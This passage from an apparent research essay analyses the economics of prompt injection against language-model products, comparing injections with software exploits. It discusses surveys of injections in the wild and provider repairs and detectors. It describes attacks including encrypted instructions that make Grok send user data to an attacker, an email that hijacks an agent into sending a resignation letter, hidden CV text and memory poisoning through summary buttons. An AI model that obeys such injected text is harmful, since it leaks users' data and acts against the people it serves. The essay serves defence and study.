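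Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied flaws that attackers were actively using. They searched records of when 11 million computers had downloaded files, looking for files that appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw they exploited. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation* gives a range of 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

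The average of 312 days is much shorter than 6.9 years. This may be because using an exploit leads to its discovery, since the RAND data included flaws that were still secret, while Bilge and Dumitras could only detect flaws that attackers had used and others had later disclosed. The two samples differ in too many ways to prove this. The jump after disclosure is easier to explain, because the original owner no longer has a secret to protect and everyone else can study the flaw.

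Most criminals don't need a zero-day. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, examined attacks on more than a million computers and found that an exploit typically stayed in use for two years before a new one replaced it. How often new exploits arrived depended on how often the maker updated the software, not on when attackers learned of a new flaw. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute the delay to the fixed development costs discussed earlier. These findings describe mass attackers, who send the same set of exploits to everyone. Allodi (2018) points out that targeted attackers instead adapt their exploits to the victim.

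If injections follow the same pattern, ordinary attackers will keep reusing a standard text until model updates make it unprofitable, and most will ignore newly published techniques until then.

### Renting to many or selling to a few

Many criminals use exploits they neither found nor wrote. They rent an exploit kit, a collection of exploits and the software that delivers them. The customer directs web traffic to the kit, which tries to break into each visitor's browser and, if it succeeds, installs the customer's malware.

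Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, called this business exploit-as-a-service. Rossow, a co-author, summarised the results in *Paper on Exploit-as-a-Service at CCS 2012*. The team found 32 malware families that spread through web pages in this way, supported by only a handful of kits. One kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the malicious links in the data.

Blackhole's author rented the kit out widely, but by January 2013 he was also buying custom exploits for a separate pack that was much more expensive and closely held, according to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013).

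He had good reason to run the two businesses separately. Each use of a secret exploit risks exposing it, because the victim or a security company may capture a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each use has a 1% chance of exposure and a replacement costs $1 million. Each attack then costs the owner an average of $10,000 in replacements, so the owner should save the exploit for targets worth more than that. If a replacement cost only $20,000, any target worth more than $200 would be worth attacking. Renting an exploit to hundreds of criminals makes exposure almost certain, so renting suits exploits that are cheap to replace or already public.

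An exposed exploit keeps some value as long as people run unpatched software, and other attackers may want it. The calculation assumes that this value is zero.

### Coruna, an exploit kit that changed hands

Google's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit through three groups in one year. The kit contained 23 exploits, which its developers combined into five complete chains. Attackers need a chain because an iPhone has several layers of protection. They use one exploit to run code in the browser, then others to get past the phone's memory protections, leave the browser's restricted area and take control of the operating system.

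Google's researchers first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer they found the same exploits on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was delivering them only to selected iPhone users in one location. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked visiting iPhones in any location. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that another company, iVerify, found the kit independently.

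Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these groups, but thinks its spread suggests an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits. A leak or theft could also explain it. This probably isn't an isolated case, since Google reported two weeks later that several groups had adopted another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword.

The kit was already out of date when Google found it. It worked only on versions of Apple's software released up to December 2023, and the browser exploit Google recovered in February 2025 used a flaw Apple had fixed 13 months earlier. All three groups were attacking people who hadn't updated their phones. The first two still chose their targets carefully, perhaps because the kit also contained unpublished techniques for defeating Apple's protections, or because they wanted to keep their spying hidden.

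The criminals changed what the kit did after breaking into a phone, attaching a program that searches the phone for bank details and steals from cryptocurrency wallets. The program's log messages are in Chinese, whereas the exploits' documentation is in fluent English. An attacker who swaps the action part of an injection template makes much the same kind of change.

### How injections compare

An injection usually takes less work to develop than an exploit. A specialist who has found a flaw takes a median of 22 days to write an exploit for it, and an attack on a phone needs several exploits. Thousands of people have produced working injections in public competitions by typing ordinary sentences, and the strategy library described earlier cost about $20 in queries. The 22 days and the $20 aren't directly comparable, because the $20 leaves out labour and the most robust models take many more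 attempts to attack.

Injections are also much less reliable than software exploits. Coruna checks the phone's model and software version, then loads the exploit written for that combination. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't check which language model or system prompt a product uses, and even if both match the ones the injection was written for, the model may respond differently on the next run. In the INFUSE benchmark, only 22% of successful attacks succeeded again when the researchers changed the surrounding software.

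Unreliability is less of a handicap for an attacker if failed attempts go unnoticed. When a model ignores an injection, it normally completes the user's task, so the user sees ordinary output, such as a summary.

Injections differ from exploits most in how easily they can be copied. Anyone who opens the source of a web page can copy an injection hidden there without understanding why it works. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes one such injection, which an author can print in white at the end of a scientific paper to target language models that review it. By contrast, Google's researchers had to undo layers of obfuscation to get at the exploits in the Coruna kit, and they learned the kit's name only because a criminal had mistakenly put a debugging version online.

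Attackers can make their text harder to find. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a page that assembled its injection after loading and then waiting, so that automatic scanners would finish before the text appeared. But the attacker still has to deliver the text to the model in a form it can interpret, so a developer who logs the model's input has a complete copy of the attack.

Someone using a copied injection or a stolen exploit may struggle to repair it when it stops working. However, Google warns that the groups with Coruna have acquired techniques they can adapt to new flaws.

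Two groups rarely find the same software flaw, so the owner of a zero-day can expect to be one of very few people who can use it. Two attackers may rarely write the same injection either, but different injections can have the same effect. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena succeeded 8,648 times, often with quite different texts against the same model. A buyer who pays for exclusive use of one text therefore can't stop a competitor from finding another that has the same effect.

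For this reason, selling a supply of new injections probably makes more sense than selling a single text. The owner of the attack-writing models described earlier could rent out access and write a new injection for each customer, as the owner of an exploit kit supplies new exploits when old ones stop working. The customer and the target would see the finished text, but not the system that produced it.

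Patches also affect exploits and injections differently. Once Apple has fixed a flaw, an exploit for it fails on every updated phone but can work for years on phones that haven't been updated. A change to a hosted model reaches every product on that version at once, but it may only make an injection less likely to work, and rewording the injection may make it effective again.

### Injections in circulation

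Microsoft (2026) found injections spreading through ready-made tools, in a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations and stores this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor asks what to buy.

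The text hardly needs an override part, because the model receives it as the user's own message. Its success depends mostly on whether the assistant accepts links with a request filled in, has a memory and doesn't block the instruction. Most major assistants accept such links, so a company can use the same wording on several of them.

Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sells security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of website code whose promoters advertise the method as a way to get cited more often by AI assistants. The tool's makers worked out the method once, and each business only has to add its own name.

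Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's recommendations. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

Other researchers have searched the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* covered about half of one month's Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive for a survey it published in April 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, used the company's monitoring data.

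| Survey | Material searched | Distinct texts | How often they recurred | Whether they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Links in email traffic, over 60 days | 50 | Not counted, but 31 companies used similar requests | Varied by assistant and over time, no rate given |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus the two search engines | 363 templates | 15,387 injections, 95% of them from 54 templates | From 0.2% to 8% of trials, depending on the page format and model |
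| Palo Alto Networks | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases described | One text appeared on two sites | No confirmed success against the ad checkers that one case targeted |
| Google | Archives of 2–3 billion pages a month | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |

Much of the repetition behind the 95% figure comes from single websites, so the figure is weaker evidence that people copy injections from one another than it appears. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, four appeared on only one site each and another on two. A site owner who adds an injection to a page design repeats it on every page without copying it from anyone. Two templates did spread widely: a request for random numbers, found on 373 sites, and an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, found on 1,018. Together they could account for up to two-thirds of the 2,042 sites with injections.

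The search method probably also made the texts look more alike than injections in general are. The researchers searched for known phrases because running a language model over 1.2 billion pages would have cost too much. They used 3,963 variations on wording such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. An injection that presented the attacker's action as a natural part of the user's task would not match any of them. Google's researchers also first searched for common phrases, then used a language model and human reviewers to remove false matches, so their survey would tend to miss the same attacks.

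Few of the people who placed the injections seem to be criminals. Site operators placed 78% of them on their own sites, often to stop companies from collecting their content or to catch automated visitors. More than half of the 15,387 injections were meant to disrupt a model, for example by making it produce garbage, while 13 were meant to steal data. A site owner who wants to keep AI companies away earns no money directly from a successful injection, so the profit calculations in the previous section fit poorly.

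Many of these texts may never reach a model. About half were in the headers a server sends with a page, which browsers don't display. A product that passes only the page's visible text to its model would leave them out.

To test whether such texts work, the researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials with plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% with formats that preserved the page's structure, partly because models often failed to produce a usable answer. The models only had to write a summary, so the trials didn't measure how often an agent with tools would carry out a harmful action.

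In one of the more serious attempts Unit 42 describes, a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden injections, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. Some were in invisible text, others in code or foreign languages. Disguising each copy differently gives the attacker several chances to get past a filter. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in use. The only injected text it describes on more than one site told an AI agent to send $5,000 to an online payment account. The two sites have similar names, so one person may well have set up both.

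*ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 CVs that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them, more than in the preceding period. But many job applicants who hide text don't write instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) shows six real, anonymized cases. The hidden text was a list of skills in one, a job history in another, the employer's own list of requirements in a third and a certificate in a fourth.

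Text like this gives the model false information but no instructions, so it isn't strictly a prompt injection. If the 1% includes such cases, the share of CVs with hidden instructions is lower. False qualifications may also be easier to reuse. *ResumeShield* notes that they can work more reliably than instructions because many screening systems sort a CV into fields before scoring it. An instruction may get lost in the sorting, but a false certificate goes into the certificates field.

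### Whether cheap copying leads to mass use

If an injection costs $20 to replace, an attacker loses little when someone discovers it, and so has reason to use it quickly and widely. Waiting is also risky, because another attacker may find a similar injection and alert the provider by using it first.

But defenders can also easily find an injection on a public page, so owners have more reason to keep an injection secret if it is expensive to replace. Suppose an injection against a very robust model costs $20,000 to replace and has a 50% chance of exposure each time its owner plants it in public. Each use costs $10,000 on average, the same as for the $1 million exploit with a 1% risk. The owner would do better to email it to one valuable target than to leave it on a website. For the $20 text, the same 50% risk costs only $10 per use, and a single page may reach thousands of products.

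On this reasoning, the public web should contain mostly crude injections that are easy to replace, while any that took a lot of work to develop stay hidden. The surveys did find mostly crude injections, but they would have found the same thing if nobody had developed better ones for criminal use, so they can't show whether anyone is hoarding injections that took more work.

The surveys show that easy copying isn't enough to cause mass attacks. Security researchers published working methods for stealing data through injections in 2025, and anyone could have copied them for free, but Google found no significant use of them on the web. Google suggests that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits, and that until recently AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even once hijacked.

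People have copied injections where the benefit is easier to get. A business that puts an injection in a summary button needs only a small change in what an assistant remembers, and it risks little if the attempt fails. Google expects criminal use to grow as agents become more capable, and it measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could mean a handful of pages or thousands.

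An injection can also become less useful as more people use it. *ResumeShield* cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped helping once it became common. An applicant with an effective injection therefore has a reason to keep it secret, but can do little to stop employers and recruiters from sharing the file that contains it. Injections that steal data don't lose value in this way, because one attacker's success doesn't prevent another's.

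## Detection and repair at the shared model

The provider of a shared model can defend many products at once because requests from all of them pass through its servers. It may notice the same injected text reaching a mail assistant and a coding tool from unrelated companies, and one change to the hosted model or its filters can then protect both. The provider can also connect an attacker's failed attempts on one product with a later success on another, which neither developer could do alone.

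OpenAI claims to use this advantage. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says it looks for attacks across all its services and uses what it finds to improve its defences. The post gives no example of a campaign caught this way, so it is weak evidence of how well this works.

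### What each repair stops

A provider can repair a weakness in several ways, which differ in how much the attacker has to change to get past them.

| Repair | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a known text | That text and close copies | The same trick in new words |
| Removing certain characters or markers from the input | Every injection that depends on them | Injections in ordinary text |
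| Updating a detector, a separate model that flags suspicious text | Texts similar to its training examples | Unfamiliar techniques, and text it can't interpret |
| Retraining the model | A whole technique, if the training examples cover it | Techniques missing from the examples |
| Replacing the model | Injections that rely on the old model's peculiarities | Injections that work on many models |

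Removing characters works well against invisible text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters but that most software doesn't display. An attacker can use them to write an instruction that a person can't see but a model may be able to read. If the provider deletes these characters from everything it receives, it removes the injection whatever its wording, without retraining any model.

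Some providers handled this centrally, while others left it to developers. Each developer then has to learn about the problem and apply the same simple filter to every source of text, or their product remains exposed. As a small side effect, a crude filter turns the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, because those emoji contain tag characters.

Detectors cover a wider range of attacks, but unevenly. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's PromptGuard detector on an agent running Qwen3-4B, using 420 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo for each attack.

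| Attack | Success without the detector | Success with it | User tasks completed without it | User tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 25.2% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 19.5% |
| Standard text from InjecAgent | 25.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 17.9% |
| Imitation message markers | 46.2% | 0.2% | 31.9% | 16.2% |
| Impersonation of the user | 27.4% | 20.0% | 50.5% | 37.6% |
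| Impersonation that also names the tools to use | 41.9% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 36.4% |

PromptGuard stopped almost all of the first three attacks, but the two that impersonate the user still succeeded about three-quarters as often as they did without it. An attacker whose text PromptGuard blocks could therefore switch to another published template. Like the filters that Chang and colleagues tested, PromptGuard deletes a tool's entire output when it flags something, which probably explains the drop in completed tasks.

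Retraining can teach the model to ignore an injection technique, so the agent can still use the rest of a document that contains an injection. Replacing the model with a newer one may disable injections fitted to the old one. However, some attacks also work on newer models, and this is especially true of the systems that write them.

### How quickly the repair has to arrive

In the earlier cost model, a repair limits N, the number of products that read the injection. If the attacker reaches λ products a day and the repair arrives after T days, the attacker reaches at most λT products before it, and the profit from them is at most:

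profit = λT(qv − c) − D

The attacker in the example spends $20,000 on discovery and gains an average of $5 per product, so they break even at 4,000 products, which takes eight days at λ = 500 products per day. A repair after two days leaves the attacker with a loss of $15,000, and one after 30 days leaves a profit of $55,000. If the attacker could reach 4,000 products in a day, the provider would have only one day to make the repair before the attacker broke even.

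T includes the time the provider takes to notice the attack. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the provider. On average, the attacker then reaches 1,000 products before the provider notices. At 500 products a day, this takes two days and leaves the provider six days to build and release a repair. A faster attacker still reaches an average of 1,000 products before the provider notices, but reaches more during those six days. At 1,000 products a day, the attacker would reach 7,000 in total and make $15,000.

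The repair can work without stopping every attempt, as long as it pushes the reuse rate below 4%. Below that rate, the illustrative attacker loses money on each further product.

The effect of a repair depends on how much of the attack the attacker can reuse afterwards. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 discovering an injection and earns $10,000 from it in the four days the provider always takes to respond. If the repair blocks only the exact text and the attacker can reword it for $1,000, each later round nets $9,000, and the attacker is in profit during the third round. If the repair blocks the whole technique and a new one costs another $20,000, the attacker loses $10,000 every round. A slower repair that blocks the technique can therefore be better than a quick block of the exact text, and a provider would ideally do both.

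### OpenAI's repairs

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated Atlas after finding a new class of injections with a language model trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model revises the text using a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It can repeat this several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI has an advantage in this search because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning.

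In one example, the attacking model put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent's model on attacks that the old one had failed to resist, and strengthened the safeguards around it. The new model had reached all Atlas users by the time of the announcement. But OpenAI doesn't say when it found the attacks, so T can't be calculated. If no criminal had found them before the repair, they reached no products before it, which is the best possible result for the provider.

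The Atlas case is favourable because OpenAI controls the model, the browser and the agent's instructions. Companies that build their own browser agents on OpenAI's models didn't necessarily get the same update. OpenAI declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

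OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model, GPT-Red, trained against several defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. On a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

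OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of direct injection containing forged reasoning, whose success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1. The rate is below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also resists more than 97% of the attacks in several of OpenAI's tests of indirect injections in browsers and developer tools. If fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded, the illustrative attack would be unprofitable at a cost of $2 per product, but it might still be profitable if each attempt were free.

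These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model should do well against attacks from the system that helped train it. In outside tests, Yin and colleagues trained a model to write attacks against GPT-5.6-Terra, another model in the same generation, and it succeeded in 45% of cases within ten tries. The two results don't conflict, because they used different models and tests, but they suggest that a very low failure rate against one attacker may not hold against another.

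This kind of retraining also takes longer than blocking a text. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red over about six months to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3. Each improvement arrived with a new model, and products still using an older model presumably kept its weaknesses unless a filter blocked the attacks. At 500 products a day, the illustrative attacker would reach about 90,000 products in six months. The provider therefore needs a filter or detector in the meantime.

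An attacker can also avoid early detection by refining an attack on a simulation of the target. GPT-Red did this before attacking the agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. If an attacker's simulation used a hosted model, the provider could see the failed attempts but would have to distinguish them from ordinary testing.

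### A data leak in Grok

A provider that can update everyone at once may still be slow to do so. On 3 June 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported a way to steal data from users of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair and didn't reply to messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes the leak as still open on 20 August.

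The user only has to ask Grok to summarise a web page that the attacker has prepared. The page contains encrypted text and everything needed to decrypt it. Grok decrypts the text by running a short program, and the attacker's instructions appear in the program's output. The instructions direct Grok to collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation, then open a web address that contains this information. The attacker's server receives the data as part of the address.

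Filters that only read the page miss the encrypted instructions because they can't decrypt them. Adversa also thinks the model is more likely to follow instructions in the output of its own program than instructions on a web page. Blocking this page's exact text would achieve little, because encrypting the same instructions with another key produces different text.

Adversa recommends repairs in the software around the model. For example, the product could process web pages in a separate session without tools, or ask the user before opening an address that contains private data. Either change could also stop many other attacks, however attackers disguised them. xAI runs both the model and the chatbot, so it could have made these changes without waiting for anyone else.

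The attack succeeded in about 40% of 20 attempts, according to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), and most failures came from errors in decryption. Adversa, which ran this small test, sells protection against such attacks and doesn't report any criminal use. Still, at 500 products a day, the illustrative attacker in the cost model would have reached 38,500 products in 77 days and made $172,500.

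A related attack on Google's Gemini became much less successful between June and August, although Adversa AI hadn't reported it because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Adversa can't tell whether new filters, a new model version or both caused the drop. An injection can therefore become much less effective without a fix for that particular attack, and outsiders often can't tell whether a provider has blocked a technique or only made one version of it less reliable.

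An earlier case suggests that a report may not lead to a repair. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a way to leak users' messages that still worked after xAI closed the report because, it said, the issue had no practical impact.

### Why retraining can miss a technique

Providers retrain a model on successful attacks, and an automated attacker can produce thousands of them. But a large collection may contain only a few techniques in many wordings.

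He and colleagues tested how much this matters with two published systems for writing injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

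They then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. One used imitation message markers, and the other two were automated searches that could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The most successful attack hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the model trained on the smaller one in 27.5%.

The 20-point difference is 19 tasks against 11, so the result is uncertain. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error would be about 21 points. Testing both models on the same tasks may make the comparison more precise, but the published totals don't show by how much. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones where simpler attacks had already worked on the original Qwen3-4B.

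He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy correct responses.

| Model and training | Injections in each collection (PISmith, RL-Hammer) | Hijacked after training on PISmith's | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 7,132 and 4,282 | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
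| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 7,132 and 4,282 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,783 and 1,671 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 1,783 and 1,671 | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, emphasises that the larger collection did worse in three of these four tests. But the two Llama collections were nearly the same size, and apart from the first row, the results differ by only one or two tasks. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a more robust model, but it is much weaker evidence that larger collections tend to make models worse.

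According to the researchers, this happens because both systems keep reusing tricks that work. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that the system could satisfy its variety feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each injection redirected the agent, without details of the task. They reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring strategies and used another language model to score how well these explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early or fell. Nobody has checked these scores against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

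The paper's own system, PIPETTE, gives better evidence that variety helps. It earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a strategy that is poorly represented in its existing collection. It produced the largest collection against Qwen3-4B, 8,299 injections, and models trained on that collection did best. The new attacks hijacked 8 of 40 tasks after reinforcement learning and 1 of 40 after supervised training. The systems also differed in how they sampled attacks, so variety may not account for all of the improvement.

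In another experiment, cited in *AutoPI* (2026), researchers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A provider that tested only the two templates could have concluded that the model was safer.

Some attacks still work even after a good repair. *SecPO* (2026) reports that retraining Qwen3.6-27B cut attack success about tenfold and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. If discovery became 5.9 times as expensive, the attacker in the illustrative case would need about 47 days to break even, up from eight. Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, which would make those 75 harder for a user to notice.

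### Products that a central repair doesn't reach

If the provider releases its repair as a new model version, products that developers have deliberately kept on an old version don't get the repair until the developers switch or the provider retires the old version. The provider can still protect those products with filters, which it can change without changing the model.

Private copies of downloaded weights get neither kind of repair automatically, and the provider can't see attacks on them either.

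Suppose a repair arrives after four days but misses 30% of products. The illustrative attacker has recovered $10,000 of the $20,000 by then. If they can identify the unrepaired products, they can attack 150 a day at an average gain of $5 each and break even 13 days later. If they can't, they must keep attacking all 500 a day. The average reuse rate then falls to 4.2% and the average gain to 10 cents per product, so recovering the remaining $10,000 takes 200 days. Developers on old versions are therefore safer if outsiders can't tell which version they use.

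Privacy rules can delay detection. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't store their text or let its staff read it. Customers with the most sensitive data are probably the most likely to ask for such contracts. An automatic filter may still be able to check each request, but the provider can't go back to investigate an attack or use it for training. If 60% of the traffic were hidden this way, the provider in the earlier example would notice an attack after an average of 2,500 attempts, up from 1,000. At 500 attempts a day, that takes five days, which leaves three days for the repair.

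A repair can also break products that weren't under attack. He and colleagues found that supervised training on RL-Hammer's injections cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. Their full method avoided this loss, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal abilities didn't suffer either. But a provider can't test every product built on its model, and a developer whose product stops working after an update has good reason to pin the old version and delay adopting the next one.

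## Software monoculture and the case for diversity

A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and so share its flaws. Security researchers debated the danger long before anyone built products on language models, mostly in relation to Microsoft Windows. In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) called Blaster exploited a flaw in Windows and infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture* (Stamp, 2004).

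### The argument against the Windows monoculture

A month after Blaster appeared, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that attacks could do damage on this scale because nearly all computers were alike. They cite a figure of 94% for Windows' share of the US consumer market in 2002. Blaster isn't their own example, but it fits each step of their argument:

1. Society depends on networked computers for electricity, air traffic control and banking, so an attack on enough of them harms everyone.
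2. Attackers can use computers that belong to other people. Whoever released Blaster didn't need to own many machines, because each infected machine helped to infect others.
3. If the machines are alike, an attack can cascade. Blaster didn't have to guess much about the next computer, which probably ran Windows too.
4. Spare machines don't help. A second computer protects a business against a random hardware fault, but if it also runs Windows, Blaster can infect both.
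5. Variety does help. Blaster couldn't use a Windows flaw to infect a computer that ran something else, just as a disease of one crop spares a farmer's other crops.
6. Buyers won't create this variety themselves. People who have to exchange Microsoft Office files with others find it hard to leave Windows, so governments should intervene.

Geer and colleagues argue that people can't be relied on to install patches, because ordinary users often don't know how and operators of critical systems are afraid a patch will break something. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September that year, about one every six or seven days. When another worm, Slammer, struck in 2003, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old.

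They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. They claimed that this would settle the problem, which is too strong, since half the computers could still fail together. But the cap would cut a worm's early infections by much more than half. If each infected computer contacts others at random, the number of infections early in the outbreak grows roughly as e^(βst), where β is the rate of contact, s is the share of computers with the flaw, and t is time. Halving s halves the exponent, which reduces the number of infections to its square root. A worm that would infect 10,000 computers if every computer had the flaw would therefore infect only about 100 in the same time if half had it.

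The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the paper. The association had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case against the company, but the paper's introduction stressed that the views were the researchers' own. The researchers added that the same argument would apply to any company with similar dominance.

### Objections and replies

Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 paper with six others. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monoculture was dangerous but found three faults in the argument.

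Computers with the same operating system aren't identical. They have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. Schneier gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. The worm never reached many of the others, so this percentage isn't a reuse rate. And an attack that fails on 99% of a billion computers can still do enormous damage.

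He also thinks the earlier paper underestimated the cost of diversity. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who understand both. One system that experts have secured may be safer than two that nobody on the staff knows well. Geer conceded in a 2004 debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, that escaping the monoculture would be neither cheap nor easy.

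Schneier argues that two systems are little better than one, whereas South American potatoes survive disease because there are hundreds of varieties. Two can even be worse if an attacker only has to break into one computer to reach the rest of a network. This last point depends on the computers trusting one another, so it applies to a company's own network but much less to two unrelated businesses.

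Stamp mostly favours diversity but has reservations about how far it can go. Computers have to follow common protocols to communicate, and an attack on a protocol works whatever software is running. The benefits of diversity are also hard to measure. He describes monoculture as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would be safer with more variety but each buyer has good reasons to choose the popular product.

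People who choose the popular product do bear some of the harm, though. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, calls this the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer common products, and infections spread faster among them, so a buyer who chooses a rarer product avoids part of this risk.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a different person from Schneier) view uniformity more favourably. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture is a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, meaning small random differences between copies of the same program. They had earlier run a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates three kinds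 of attack. The table's last column adds a counterpart for each in products built on language models.

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of diversity | Counterpart in an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake by whoever set up the computer | Harmful, because experts can secure one standard set-up more easily than thousands of different ones | A mail assistant that can write to any address when it only needs to draft replies |
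| Technology | A flaw in the program itself | Helpful, because an exploit for one program may fail on another | A model that follows instructions in a web page |
| Trust | One computer's trust in another | Harmful, because the attacker can choose the weakest computer as a way in | An agent that acts on whatever another agent sends it |

The case for uniformity depends on the belief that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, though the report acknowledges that the participants had no data on this. The report also predicts that attackers would turn to technology attacks once a standard set-up removed the easy mistakes, so Birman and Schneider want automated diversity as well.

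### Artificial diversity

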